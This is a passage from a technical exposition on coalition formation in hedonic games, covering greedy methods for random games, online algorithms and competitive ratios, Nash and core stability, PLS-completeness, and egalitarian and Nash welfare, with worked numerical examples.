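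The hub games that make sums so hard to approximate therefore don't cause the same difficulty in fractional games. With sums, the hub and a group of ω agents who don't dislike each other have a welfare of 2ω, which grows in proportion to the size of the group. Under the fractional rule, their welfare is 2ω/(ω + 1), which is always below 2, and pairing the hub with any other agent already gives a welfare of 1.

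## Random games and agents who arrive one by one

The hardness results rely on games with a very particular structure. Enemy-averse games become much easier when friends and enemies are assigned at random. A simple greedy method gets within a constant factor of the optimum in almost every large game of this kind. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this for all enemy-averse games.

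### Friends by chance

Suppose any two agents are mutual friends with probability q and mutual enemies otherwise, independently of all other pairs. Bullinger and colleagues study this model in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*. They use a greedy method that Bullinger and Kraiczy adapted in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024) from Grimmett and McDiarmid's 1975 algorithm for colouring random networks.

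Let b = 1/q, and let the target size t be half of log_b n, rounded up.

1. Start a group with any remaining agent.
2. Go through the other remaining agents and add each one who is friends with everybody in the group so far, until the group has t members.
3. If the group reaches t members, make it a coalition and start again with the remaining agents. Otherwise stop and leave them all alone.

An agent fits into a group of s members with probability q^s, so finding the next member takes b^s attempts on average. The last member takes the most attempts, but still fewer than √n on average, because s is then below half of log_b n. Forming the whole group takes fewer than √n/(1 − q) attempts on average. The method never checks the values between two agents who both remain for the next group, so the same probabilities apply to every group. The search therefore rarely fails until few agents are left.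 With high probability, all but n/(log_b n)² agents end up in a group of t members.

With q = 1/2 and a million agents, t is 10, and forming a group takes 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,022 attempts on average. The method continues until only a few thousand agents remain, so more than 99 per cent of agents get a utility of 9.

No partition does much better. Enmity is mutual here, so every coalition in an optimal partition is a group of mutual friends. The expected number of such groups with s members is at most

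n^s/s! · q^(s(s−1)/2) = (n · q^((s−1)/2))^s / s!.

Once s − 1 reaches 2 log_b n, the bracket is at most 1 and the expected number is at most 1/s!, which is tiny. Almost certainly, then, no agent can get more than 2 log_b n. In the example this limit is 39, so the ratio is about 4.3. It approaches 4 as n grows, for any fixed q. (Bullinger and colleagues use rougher estimates, which give 16.)

If each group grows until nobody else fits, the groups have close to log_b n members for large n, which lowers the ratio to about 2. A theorem by Bollobás on colouring random networks implies that the optimum is close to 2n log_b n, so the greedy method loses about half of the optimal welfare.

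All this requires n to be large compared with 1/q. The target size is at least 2 only when n exceeds 1/q². If each pair has a 1 in 20 chance of being friends, a game with 400 agents or fewer has a target size of 1, so the method puts each agent in a coalition of one, and a maximum-weight matching is the better choice.

### Teams with one member per role

In the staffing problem from the first section, a team should have at most one person in each role. Bullinger and colleagues model this with k roles of n/k people each. Two people in the same role are always enemies, while those in different roles are enemies with probability p = 1 − q, perhaps because they cannot work together. A team has at most k members, so welfare is at most n(k − 1).

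The greedy method again adds people who fit until nobody else fits. It keeps the team if only a small share of the roles is missing; otherwise it stops. Whether it succeeds depends on how p compares with 1/k. If p = a/k for a constant a, the probability that a candidate for the last place gets on with all the others is about e^(−a), however large k is. As long as each role still has plenty of unassigned people, one of them will almost certainly fit.

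With 1,000 people in ten roles and p = 1/10, a candidate for the last place in a team fits with probability 0.9^9, or about 39 per cent. When 20 candidates are left, the chance that none fits is below 1 in 10,000. The first 80 teams are almost certain to be complete, with a total welfare of 80 × 90 = 7,200. No partition can exceed 9,000, so the ratio is at most 1.25 even if the last 200 people form no teams.

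Bullinger and colleagues prove a constant ratio whenever p is of order 1/k and each role has many more than log n members. They compare the result with nk, which gives a bound close to k/(k − 1). Comparing it with the true limit of n(k − 1) gives a ratio close to 1 for large n.

If p is constant and there are many roles, complete teams are practically impossible to form. With 30 roles and p = 1/3, fewer than 1 in 100,000 candidates would get on with all 29 teammates. The k roles can instead be divided into about pk sets of about 1/p roles each, with teams formed within each set. In this example, that gives ten sets of three roles. Within a set, p is about 1 divided by the number of roles, so the greedy method again fills nearly all the teams.

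Each person then gets about 1/p − 1, which does not grow with n. With high probability, no group of mutual friends has more than (2/p)·ln n + 1 members, so the ratio is O(log n). When p is above 1/2, 1/p rounds down to 1, and sets of one role produce no teams. Sets of two roles avoid this problem, because the greedy method works for any fixed number of roles when p is fixed.

The ratio contains a logarithm only because the sets are kept small. If every role has well over √n · ln n members, we can use sets of about half of log_b n roles, or all the roles if there are fewer. A candidate for the last place in a team then fits with probability at least about 1/√n, which is enough to fill most teams, and the ratio becomes constant. For example, suppose 10,000 people are split among 20 roles and p = 1/2. Sets of two roles give each person a utility of 1, while sets of five give 4. Teams of five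 can be filled because each role has 500 people and 1 in 16 candidates fits the last place.

If some roles have more people than others, the method ignores the extra people. This worsens the result by only a constant factor if the number of people in the smallest role is at least a fixed fraction of the number in the largest.

### When enemies do little harm

Bullinger and Kraiczy draw every value independently and uniformly at random between −1 and 1. Bullinger and colleagues suggest studying welfare in these games as future work, and a short argument gives a constant ratio for them.

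One method places the agents one at a time on one of two sides, always choosing the side where the agent's pair values have the larger sum. If these sums are L on the left and R on the right, the agent contributes the larger one, which is (L + R)/2 + |L − R|/2. Over all agents, the first terms add up to half the sum of all pair values, which is 0 on average. The average of two random values has variance 1/6, so for the i-th agent |L − R| is about √((i − 1)/(3π)) on average. Adding this up over all agents gives an expected welfare of about 0.217·n^1.5.

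The upper bound starts from any fixed split into two sides, whose correlation welfare has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about n/√12. There are fewer than 2^n splits, so the largest correlation welfare among them is at most about √(2n · ln 2) standard deviations, or 0.34·n^1.5. By the coin-toss argument from the section on games with V ≥ 0, the optimal social welfare is at most twice this maximum, or 0.68·n^1.5, which gives a ratio of a little over 3.

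With a million agents, this method forms two groups of about half a million each, with an average utility of about 217. The greedy method from Bullinger and Kraiczy's paper, which groups agents who value each other at 1/2 or more, forms groups of three with an average utility of 1.5. Small groups of friends are a good solution only if having an enemy in the group greatly lowers an agent's utility.

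The method places each agent on one of the two sides using only that agent's values for the agents already placed. It would therefore work just as well if the agents arrived one by one and the planner had to place each immediately.

### Deciding before everyone has arrived

Such *online* problems are common. *On the Online Coalition Structure Generation Problem* (Flammini, Monaco and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a research institute that hires people over time and finds it costly to move them between departments later. When an agent arrives, the planner learns the values between it and the earlier agents. The planner must add it to an existing coalition or start a new one, and cannot change this decision.

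An online algorithm has a *competitive ratio* of c if, for every game and order of arrival, its final welfare is at least 1/c of the optimum for the complete game. A planner who knew the whole game from the start could reach this optimum, so the ratio measures how much welfare the algorithm loses by lacking that information. It can be high even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time.

The *greedy algorithm* adds each new agent to the coalition where it raises welfare most, or puts it in a coalition of its own if joining any existing one would not raise welfare. In the running example with sums, the order a, b, c, d, e leads to the optimal partition, with a welfare of 20. The order d, e, c, b, a leads to {c,d,e},{a,b}, with a welfare of 16, because c joins d and e before its other friends arrive. Across all 120 orders, the final welfare is 16, 18 or 20.

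Online algorithms can do much worse in other games. Suppose that the first two agents value each other at 1. An algorithm must put them together, because if it separates them and nobody else arrives, it gets no welfare when 2 was possible. Now n − 2 more agents arrive, whose mutual values are W with the first agent, −W with the second and 0 with each other. Joining the pair adds nothing, so the algorithm's welfare stays at 2. The optimum leaves the second agent alone and puts everyone else together, for a welfare of 2W(n − 2).

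The ratio is therefore at least W(n − 2), where W is the largest absolute value in a game whose smallest non-zero absolute value is 1. Flammini and colleagues show that the greedy algorithm matches this bound, with a ratio of W(n − 2) or n − 1, whichever is larger. Without a limit on W, no deterministic algorithm has a finite competitive ratio.

### Breaking up a coalition

Bullinger and Romen allow the planner to split a coalition into single agents when a new agent arrives. This removes the dependence on W, even for an algorithm that forms only pairs.

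The algorithm breaks up a pair only for a new one worth at least t times as much. If it did so for every small gain, it could end with only one pair when about n/2 were possible. This happens when agents arrive in a line and each values the next slightly more than the previous one, so the algorithm breaks up the last pair each time. If t is too low, the algorithm gives up too many old pairs, and if t is too high, it rejects too many new ones. A maximum-weight matching is worth at most 2t + 1 + 1/(t − 1) times as much as the algorithm's matching, a bound that goes back to McGregor's work on matchings in data streams. This ratio is lowest at t = 1 + √2/2, or about 1.71, where it equals 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. No deterministic online matching algorithm can guarantee a lower ratio.

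Since a maximum-weight matching is an n-approximation in additively separable games, the algorithm has a competitive ratio of about 5.83n. Bullinger and Romen also prove that no deterministic algorithm has a ratio below n/12, so the best possible ratio grows in proportion to n.

In the proof, the i-th agent values one member of every existing pair at −n^i and everyone else at n^i, so joining a pair gains nothing. Each newcomer's values are n times larger than the previous one's, so the algorithm has to keep forming pairs with newcomers. If it forms a group of three, all later agents are neutral, and it has missed a pair worth far more than its whole partition. If it never forms such a group, its final welfare is at most 4n^n. But the last agent could have shared a coalition with at least half of the others, valuing each at n^n, and the negative values among those agents are smaller by a factor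 of at least n.

### Arrival in random order

A planner who cannot break up coalitions may have no reason to expect the agents to arrive in an unfavourable order. For this case, Bullinger and Romen let an adversary choose the game but have the agents arrive in random order, and they measure expected welfare.

When agents arrive in random order, the greedy algorithm can group an agent with a minor friend before a much better partner arrives. Suppose that a and b value each other at 1. Another k agents, a's minor friends, are each worth a tiny amount to a, and k more are each worth a tiny amount to b. All other values are −1. The algorithm pairs a with b only if a arrives before b and both arrive before all of a's minor friends, or if the same holds with a and b swapped. The probability of this is 2/((k + 1)(k + 2)). With 22 agents, k is 10 and the probability is 1 in 66. The algorithm's ratio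 therefore grows like n².

Leaving some agents alone at first improves this ratio to order n. If n is even and known, the algorithm leaves the first n/2 agents alone and places the others greedily. When the i-th agent of the second half arrives, the i − 1 before it have joined at most i − 1 agents from the first half. At least one of its i favourites there is still alone, so it can gain at least its i-th highest value. It is equally likely to have any position in the second half, so on average it gains at least 2/n of the sum of its positive values for the first half. The two agents in a positive pair fall in different halves with probability at least 1/2, so the expected pair value is at least P/n, where P is again the sum of all positive pair values. No partition has a pair value above P, so the ratio is at most n. If n is unknown, the algorithm can repeat this on batches of 2, 4, 8 and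 so on, which worsens the ratio by another constant factor.

Whether the ratio must grow with n is an open question. Bullinger and Romen conjecture that no constant ratio is possible, but the best known lower bound is 3.

### Fractional games

In fractional games, a maximum-weight matching has at least half of the optimal welfare, so an online matching algorithm loses at most a factor of 2 beyond its own matching ratio. If decisions are final, the best ratio for deterministic algorithms is 4W, which is again unbounded. The ratio drops to 4 when all values are symmetric and equal to 0 or 1.

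If the planner can dissolve coalitions, the pairing algorithm has a ratio of 2 × (3 + 2√2) = 6 + 4√2, or about 11.7, so it always achieves at least about 8.6% of the optimal welfare. Bullinger and colleagues prove in *The Power of Matching for Online Fractional Hedonic Games* that no deterministic algorithm has a better ratio.

Their lower bound uses stars like the hub coalitions in the previous section, where many agents share one friend and are neutral to each other. The adversary sends groups of such agents to both members of the algorithm's current pair, with slowly rising values. All the others strongly dislike each other, so the algorithm can never hold more than one useful pair. Each time it switches to a better pair, it leaves behind agents who could have formed a star worth almost twice as much as a pair. The resulting bound is double the earlier limit of 3 + 2√2 for matchings.

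With random arrival and final decisions, a randomised matching algorithm has a ratio of about 6 for large n, and no algorithm has a ratio below 3. The lower bound comes from two games. In the first, agent a has many friends, each worth far more than the one before. In the second, another agent b also has friends, and a and b value each other more than anyone else. An algorithm cannot distinguish the games until both a and b have arrived. To have a ratio of 3 in the first game, it must commit a to a friend with a probability of about 2/3. But then, in the second game, a is still free for b only about a third of the time.

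This argument depends on the algorithm not being given the number of agents, n, in advance. If n is given, an algorithm by Ezra and co-authors gets within a factor of 2.4 of the best matching for large n, so it has a ratio of 4.8 in fractional games. Nobody has closed the gap between 3 and 6 for an unknown n.

### What chance says about real groups

The results for random games show that hard enemy-averse games are rare when all pairs are independent, but people's friendships are not independent. Suppose that 1,001 employees work in 91 offices of 11, and that everyone is friends with the people in their own office and enemies with everyone else. Then 1 per cent of pairs are friends. A random game with the same share of friends would probably contain no group of four mutual friends, so nobody could get more than 2, whereas everyone can get 10 in the office game.

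The greedy method with a target size would leave each of these employees alone, since 1,001 is far below 1/q² = 10,000. Without the target, it finds every office. A planner should therefore let each group grow until nobody else fits, and be cautious about estimates of the optimum from random games. An upper bound computed from the actual values, such as the one from the linear program, does not depend on how the values arose.

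The model with roles is closer to a real staffing problem, but it still assumes that conflicts are spread evenly. One project manager who clashes with nearly everyone affects only one team, so the method loses little. But if all designers clash with most engineers, a candidate's chance of fitting depends on who is already in the team, and the 39 per cent calculation no longer applies.

The guarantees for random arrival hold for any values, as long as the order is random. A random order is plausible for players who join an online game, but less so for a company that hires whole teams from a competitor or recruits through its employees' friends. The algorithm that waits for half of the agents would then often leave good partners unpaired because they arrived together in the first half. A planner who expects such arrivals has more reason to keep the option of breaking up pairs, since the guarantee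 with that option holds for every order.

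## What the best partition has to do with Nash stability

In an additively separable game with symmetric values, a partition with the highest social welfare is Nash stable, meaning that no single agent has a reason to move. Bogomolnaia and Jackson prove this in a few lines, and their proof also gives a way to improve partitions that are not optimal.

### Why nobody wants to leave the best partition

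Suppose agent i moves from coalition C to coalition D and gains δ, which is the sum of i's values for the members of D minus the sum of its values for the others in C. The members of D gain their values for i, and those left in C lose theirs. Since values are symmetric, the other agents together also gain δ, so social welfare rises by 2δ. The argument still holds if i leaves to be alone, because D is then empty.

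In the running example, the partition {a,b},{c},{d,e} has a welfare of 10. If c joins a and b, c gains 3 + 2 = 5, a gains 3 and b gains 2, so welfare rises by 10 to the optimum of 20.

If a partition has the highest possible welfare, no move can raise that welfare, so no agent can gain by moving and the partition is Nash stable. Requiring Nash stability therefore doesn't lower the maximum welfare. Fioravantes and colleagues point out that this remains true under a cap on coalition size if agents can move only to coalitions with a free place.

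The argument also limits how much an agent can gain by moving when the partition is not optimal. If the partition's welfare is at most g below the optimum, no single move gains an agent more than g/2. A planner can therefore use an upper bound on the optimum, such as the one from the linear program, to calculate the most any agent could gain by moving. For example, the matching {a,b},{c,d},{e} has a welfare of 18 and the upper bound is 20, so no agent can gain more than 1.

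This matching is Nash stable, though not optimal, because no agent can gain by leaving its coalition. Agent c would fall from 6 to 5 by joining a and b, and every other move also lowers the mover's utility by at least 1. To reach the optimum, c would have to accept a loss of 1, which lowers welfare to 16, before d could gain 2 by joining e. Checking all 52 partitions shows that this matching and the optimum are the only Nash stable ones.

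Who moves first can affect which of the two partitions the agents reach on their own. Suppose everyone starts alone and each agent moves to the coalition it likes best. If c moves first, it joins d, and the process ends with a total welfare of 18. If b joins a and e joins d before c moves, c prefers joining a and b to joining d and e, and the process ends with a total welfare of 20.

### How bad a stable partition can be

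In the running example, the worse stable partition is only 10 per cent below the optimum, but with negative values the loss has no limit. Suppose four agents have these symmetric values:

- 1 for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4,
- 100 for the pairs 1–3 and 2–4,
- −100 for the pairs 1–4 and 2–3.

The partition {1,2},{3,4} has a welfare of 4. An agent who joins the other pair gets 100 − 100 = 0, which is less than the 1 it has now, so the partition is Nash stable. The optimum, {1,3},{2,4}, has a welfare of 400. If we change the values of 1–2 and 3–4 to 0, {1,2},{3,4} is still Nash stable but has a welfare of 0. Agents 1 and 3 would both gain by leaving their partners to form a pair, but Nash stability requires only that no single agent can gain by moving.

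When no value is negative, a Nash stable partition with m coalitions is an m-approximation. No agent gains by joining another coalition, so its values for the members of any one coalition add up to at most its current utility, and its values for everyone add up to at most m times that utility. Summing over all agents gives V ≤ m · SW, and no partition has a welfare above V. An agent who is alone in such a partition must value everyone at 0, so we can ignore it. All the other coalitions have at least two members, so the ratio is at most n/2.

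Some games reach this ratio. Suppose ten couples each have one member in a red team and one in a blue team. Partners value each other at 1, as do teammates, and all other values are 0. If each couple forms a coalition, everyone gets 1. An agent who joined another couple would also get 1, from the one teammate there, so the couples are Nash stable. Their total welfare is 20, while the grand coalition gives everyone 10, for a welfare of 200. Aloisio, Flammini and Vinci (2020), in *The Impact of Selfishness in Hypergraph Hedonic Games*, prove that the worst ratio grows in proportion to n. Their theorem also covers games where groups of three or more agents have values of their own.

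In fractional games, even the best Nash stable partition can be far from optimal. The potential argument fails because a newcomer also dilutes the utility of everyone else in the coalition. Suppose x and y value each other at 1, x and each of 98 other agents value each other at 0.001, and all other values are 0. The best partition pairs x with y and leaves the others alone, for a welfare of 1. But every agent except x gets positive utility when it is with x and 0 otherwise, so the grand coalition is the only Nash stable partition. Its welfare is only about 0.022, lower by a factor of about 46.

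Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues show in *Nash Stable Outcomes in Fractional Hedonic Games* that losses of order n are the worst possible when no value is negative. In that case, the optimal welfare is at most n − 1 times the welfare of any Nash stable partition. To see why, let v be agent i's highest value for anyone. If i is not already with the agent it values at v, it could join that agent's coalition, so i gets at least v/n in a Nash stable partition. No partition gives i more than v(n − 1)/n, so every agent gets at least 1/(n − 1) as much utility in a Nash stable partition as in the optimal one.

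The same reasoning works for modified fractional games, where i gets at least v/(n − 1) and at most v. *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2018) proves the ratio of n − 1 for these games. In the example with x and y, the ratio under the modified rule is about 90, close to the limit of 99. With negative values, a fractional game may have no Nash stable partition.

### Finding a stable partition by local search

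In a symmetric additively separable game, we can find a Nash stable partition by starting from any partition and letting agents make improving moves, one at a time. Each move raises total welfare, so no partition recurs. Since there are finitely many partitions, the process ends at one where no agent can gain by moving. This final partition has at least as much welfare as the first. We can therefore apply improving moves to the result of any approximation algorithm to get a Nash stable partition with the same welfare guarantee.

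This is an example of *local search*. The class PLS, for "polynomial local search", contains the problems that come with three polynomial-time algorithms:

- one that produces some initial solution,
- one that computes the value of any solution,
- one that finds a better solution among the neighbours of a given solution, or reports that there is none.

The goal is to find a *local optimum*, a partition whose social welfare can't be increased by moving one agent. The local optima are exactly the Nash stable partitions. Finding each improving move is easy, because there are only n agents and at most n places for each to go, but the number of moves needed to reach a local optimum this way can grow exponentially with n.

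Gairing and Savani (2015) show in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* that finding a Nash stable partition is *PLS-complete*, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PLS, including some that researchers have tried to solve for decades. Their proof starts from a PLS-complete problem in which each agent must choose one of two parties and wants the others in its party to have the highest total value to it. A hedonic game can have more than two coalitions, so they add two hubs, much like those in the proof that maximising welfare is NP-hard. They set the values so that every Nash stable partition puts the hubs in different coalitions and every other agent with one of them.

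Each agent values both hubs equally, so only the original values affect its choice between them. The Nash stable partitions therefore correspond exactly to the stable choices of party.

A local optimum can have less than the highest welfare, as an example with the same hubs shows. The network is a ring of four nodes with a weight of 1 on each link, turned into a game as in the proof for MaxCut. If nodes 1 and 2 are with one hub and nodes 3 and 4 with the other, each node has one neighbour on each side, so nobody gains by switching. This partition cuts two links and has a welfare of 28. Putting nodes 1 and 3 on one side and 2 and 4 on the other cuts all four links, for a welfare of 32.

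Finding a Nash stable partition is probably easier than finding a partition with the highest total welfare. Maximising welfare is NP-hard, but if a PLS problem such as finding a Nash stable partition were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have proofs that we can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the two classes differ.

If all values are whole numbers, each improving move raises the sum of pair values inside coalitions by at least 1. If everyone starts alone, there can be at most P moves, where P is again the sum of the positive pair values. That means at most 16 moves in the running example and at most 4,950 for 100 agents with values of 1 and −1. A computer can therefore find a Nash stable partition for those 100 agents almost immediately, yet finding the best partition is NP-hard even when all values are 1 or −1. Improving moves can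 take exponentially long only when the values have many digits.

A planner who has such values can ignore very small improvements. Suppose 1,000 agents start from a maximum-weight matching, and the planner accepts a move only if it raises welfare by at least 0.001 per cent. The optimum is at most 1,000 times the welfare of the matching, so there can be at most about 691,000 moves. When no such moves are left, the partition may not be exactly Nash stable, but no agent can gain more than half a per cent of the average utility by moving, and few people would change teams for so little.

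The structure of the game helps in finding a Nash stable partition only if it makes the best partition easy to compute. Hanaka and colleagues note that an algorithm for the best partition also yields a Nash stable one, so both are easy to find in symmetric games on tree-like networks. In *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016), the network instead determines which agents can form a coalition, and any two agents may have a non-zero value for each other. The paper proves that finding a Nash stable partition remains PLS-complete when this network is a star. Every coalition of two or more must then contain the central agent, so the others can only join that agent or be alone.

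### When others must agree to a move

A department may be able to turn away newcomers or stop its members from leaving. Weaker kinds of stability allow for this by counting only the moves that others accept. A coalition accepts a move if none of its other members would lose. A partition is *individually stable* if no agent can gain by a move that the coalition it joins would accept, and *contractually Nash stable* if no agent can gain by a move that the coalition it leaves would accept. It is *contractually individually stable* if no agent can gain by a move that both coalitions would accept.

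Any Nash stable partition has all three properties, so the welfare optimum of a symmetric game has them too. Gairing and Savani determined how hard it is to find such partitions in symmetric additively separable games:

| Who must agree to a move | Finding a stable partition |
|---|---|
| nobody | PLS-complete |
| everyone in the new coalition | PLS-complete |
| a majority in the new coalition | PLS-complete |
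| everyone in the old coalition | polynomial time |
| everyone in both coalitions | polynomial time |
| a majority in each coalition | polynomial time |
| a majority in the old coalition | left open |

The problem is easy when agents can veto departures from their coalition, because friends stop each other from leaving. Suppose every agent starts alone. An agent joins a coalition only if its values for the members have a positive sum, so it has at least one friend there. The friendship is mutual, so each of the two would veto the other's departure. Therefore, only agents who are alone can still move. Each move reduces the number of coalitions by one, so the process ends after at most n − 1 moves.

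### One-sided values

When values are not symmetric, an agent's move can lower welfare, and a Nash stable partition may not exist. Suppose there are only two agents, i and j, where i values j at 10 and j values i at −4. If they are together, welfare is 10 − 4 = 6. Agent j gains 4 by leaving, but i loses 10, so welfare falls by 6. If they are apart, i gains 10 by joining j. So neither of the two possible partitions is Nash stable.

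Averaging the two values hides this conflict, because both agents then seem content with a value of 3 each. A planner who computes a partition from averaged values should therefore use the original values to check which agents have negative utility.

In larger games, even deciding whether a stable partition exists can be hard. Aziz and colleagues cite a proof by Sung and Dimitrov that this is NP-hard for Nash stability in additively separable games. Letting the agents move does not avoid the problem. In *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, Zech and Bullinger (2025) prove that it is computationally hard to decide whether some sequence of improving moves leads to a stable partition, and also whether every sequence does. Their results cover a wide range of stability notions, in additively separable games and in both kinds of fractional game. To build the hard games, they need only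 one suitable game without a stable partition.

Moves always end if everyone in both coalitions must agree to them. The agent who moves gains and nobody else loses, so welfare rises each time, even with one-sided values. If everyone starts alone, nobody's utility ever falls below 0. Zech and Bullinger show that in additively separable games, some sequence of such moves always reaches a stable partition in a number of moves proportional to n. But other sequences can take exponentially many moves, and it is unclear how to find a short one efficiently. The stable partition can also have low welfare. If i and j start alone, they stay apart with a welfare of 0, because j would not let i join. If they start together, they stay together, because i would not let j leave.

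Even when a Nash stable partition exists, it may have less welfare than the optimum. In the earlier enemy-averse game with five agents, only agent 1 has an enemy, and the grand coalition is optimal with a welfare of 14. Agent 1 gets −2 there and would leave. Once it is alone, nobody wants to move, and welfare is 12. Such losses are limited in enemy-averse games. An agent does at least as well as it would alone only if its coalition contains none of its enemies, and the best partition into groups of mutual friends is always within a factor of about 1.21 of the optimum. With general values, ensuring that nobody has negative utility can eliminate all the welfare, as it does for i and j.

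### Maximising the lowest utility

A planner who worries about agents like j can choose an objective that gives more weight to those who do badly. One such objective is *egalitarian welfare*, the lowest utility of any agent. In the running example, the partition {a,b,c},{d,e} also maximises egalitarian welfare, because its lowest utility is 2 and agent e cannot get more than 2 in any coalition. The matching leaves e alone, so its egalitarian welfare is 0.

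For enemy-averse games, Elkind and colleagues give an (n − 1)-approximation. Everyone can have positive utility only if the agents can form groups of two or more mutual friends. We can split any such group into pairs and triangles, and Hell and Kirkpatrick's algorithm finds a division of all the agents into pairs and triangles of friends if one exists. Everyone then gets at least 1, and nobody can get more than n − 1 in any partition. If no such division exists, the optimum is 0, and leaving everyone alone achieves it.

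Achieving a ratio of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any fixed ε > 0. The proof starts from the problem of dividing a network of m nodes into as few groups of mutually linked nodes as possible, which is just as hard to approximate. The game has one agent for each node and m extra agents who are friends with everyone. If the network can be divided into k such groups, spreading the extra agents evenly over them gives everyone a utility of at least m/k − 1. Conversely, if everyone gets at least s, each coalition has at least s + 1 members, so there are at most 2m/(s + 1) coalitions. A partition in which the lowest utility is high therefore divides the network into few groups.

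In friend-appreciating games, if the agent with the fewest friends has f of them, the optimum, meaning the highest possible lowest utility, is at most f and more than f − 1. The lower bound holds because the grand coalition gives every agent all its friends, and its enemies lower its utility by less than 1. When f is 1, this range starts at 0, so agents with a single friend are the difficult case. Elkind and colleagues handle them with a lottery between two partitions. One keeps all connected groups together, and the other uses only the friendships reported by agents with a single friend, which gives those agents smaller coalitions. With suitable probabilities, every agent's expected utility is more than half of the optimum. The guarantee holds only on average, since the second partition may leave some of the other agents alone.

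### Nash welfare is not Nash stability

Pagano and Schlenga study *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of the agents' utilities. It applies only to partitions where no agent has a negative utility, and it is 0 if any agent's utility is 0. If an agent doubles all its values, the Nash welfare of every partition is multiplied by the same factor, so the agent cannot change which partition is best by exaggerating in this way.

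Both Nash welfare and Nash stability take their names from John Nash, but they come from different parts of his work. Nash welfare goes back to his theory of bargaining, and Nash stability to his notion of equilibrium. A partition can have either property without the other. Suppose p, q and r are mutual friends, s is friends only with r, and the game is enemy-averse:

| | {p,q},{r,s} | {p,q,r},{s} |
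|---|---|---|
| Utilities of p, q, r, s | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| Social welfare | 4 | **6** |
| Egalitarian welfare | **1** | 0 |
| Nash welfare | **1** | 0 |
| Nash stable | no | yes |

The first partition maximises Nash welfare but is not Nash stable, because r would gain by joining p and q, who would welcome the move. The second maximises social welfare and is Nash stable, but it leaves s alone.

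When values are symmetric, any partition with positive Nash welfare is contractually Nash stable, which is weaker than Nash stable. Every agent has positive utility, so each has at least one friend in its coalition who would object to its departure. In the table, s would stop r from leaving. This holds even if the partition is a poor approximation of the highest Nash welfare. A partition that approximates the highest social welfare well may not be contractually Nash stable until we apply improving moves.

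Nash welfare does not always favour coalitions of equal size. Suppose two triangles of friends each form a coalition, and one agent in the second triangle is also friends with everyone in the first. If that agent moves to the first coalition, Nash welfare, the product of the six utilities, rises from 2⁶ = 64 to 3⁴ · 1² = 81, but the utility of each of the two agents left behind drops from 2 to 1. A planner who cares most about the worst-off should therefore use egalitarian welfare.

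Maximising Nash welfare is NP-hard even in symmetric enemy-averse games. The division into pairs and triangles again gives an (n − 1)-approximation, or an (s − 1)-approximation if coalitions can have at most s members. For general additively separable games, Pagano and Schlenga prove that achieving an approximation ratio below 1.0000759 is NP-hard. They do not know whether the ratio of n − 1 for enemy-averse games can be improved.

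A limit on the number of coalitions can make the problem much harder. If an enemy-averse game allows at most two coalitions, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the highest Nash welfare. With a limit of three or more, deciding whether any partition has positive Nash welfare is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a finite approximation ratio unless P = NP. Colouring a network is similarly easy with two colours and NP-hard with three. If enemies must have different colours, each colour is a group of mutual friends.

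## The core, Pareto optimality and the welfare cost of stability

The best partition in the running example, {a,b,c},{d,e}, is Nash stable but not core stable. A group *blocks* a partition if all its members would be better off in a coalition of their own, and a partition is core stable if no group blocks it. Here c and d block the partition, because forming a pair would raise c's utility from 5 to 6 and d's from 2 to 6.

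When c and d leave, total welfare falls from 20 to 18. The tie between them adds 6 to the utility of each, or 12 in total. They lose ties to a, b and e worth 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and the agents they leave behind lose the same 7. The pair therefore gains 12 − 7 = 5, while total welfare falls by 14 − 12 = 2. When a single agent moves, every tie it gains or loses is with another agent who gains or loses the same amount, so the mover's utility and total welfare rise or fall together.

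The resulting partition, {a,b},{c,d},{e}, is core stable. Every coalition that gives c more than 6 also contains d, who gets at most 5 there, so no blocking group contains c. Without c, d can get at most 2, and neither a nor b can get more than 3. The only friend of e is d. Checking the other 51 partitions shows that each has a blocking group. This partition is also core stable under the fractional rule, where it also has the highest welfare.

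### How much welfare the core can cost

Two ratios measure the welfare lost by requiring stability. The *price of anarchy* is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst stable partition, and the *price of stability* is the optimal welfare divided by that of the best stable one. Both depend on the kind of stability. In the running example, only one partition is core stable, so both ratios for the core are 20/18 = 10/9.

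In symmetric additively separable games, every core-stable partition has at least half the optimal welfare. Let π be a core-stable partition, let C be a coalition in an optimal partition, and let W be the sum of the pair values within C.

1. C does not block π, so some member gets at least as much in π as in C. Set this agent aside.
2. The remaining members do not block π either, so one of them gets at least as much in π as it would with the other remaining members. Set this agent aside too, and continue until nobody is left.
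3. Each pair value in C counts once in these comparisons, when we set aside the first of its two agents. The members of C therefore have a total utility of at least W in π, which is half of the 2W they have in C.

Both fractional rules allow the same argument, because the shrinking groups in step 2 divide by less than C does. (If an agent's values for the remaining members have a negative sum, we use the fact that nobody has negative utility in a core-stable partition.)

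Half is the best possible guarantee under all three rules. Suppose four agents are in a row, with values of 1, 1.01 and 1 between neighbours and −10 between all other pairs. Only neighbours can share a coalition without someone preferring to be alone. The middle two block any partition that separates them, so the only core-stable partition pairs them and leaves the ends alone. Under the sum rule, this partition has a welfare of 2.02, while pairing the first two agents and the last two gives 4.

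Nash stability gives no such guarantee, since the earlier game with values of 100 and −100 has a Nash stable partition with a hundredth of the optimal welfare. The core also gives no guarantee when values are asymmetric. If i values j at 10 and j values i at −4, the only core-stable partition separates them and has a welfare of 0, while putting them together would give 6.

For modified fractional games, *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* proves that a core-stable partition always exists and that the core price of stability is 2. It also gives an upper bound of 4 on the core price of anarchy, which the argument above lowers to 2. A simple way to find a core-stable partition is to repeatedly pair the two remaining agents with the highest positive value for each other. No blocking group can contain anyone from the first pair, because both agents already get the highest value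 and an average cannot exceed it. The same reasoning then applies to each later pair.

### Deciding whether a core-stable partition exists

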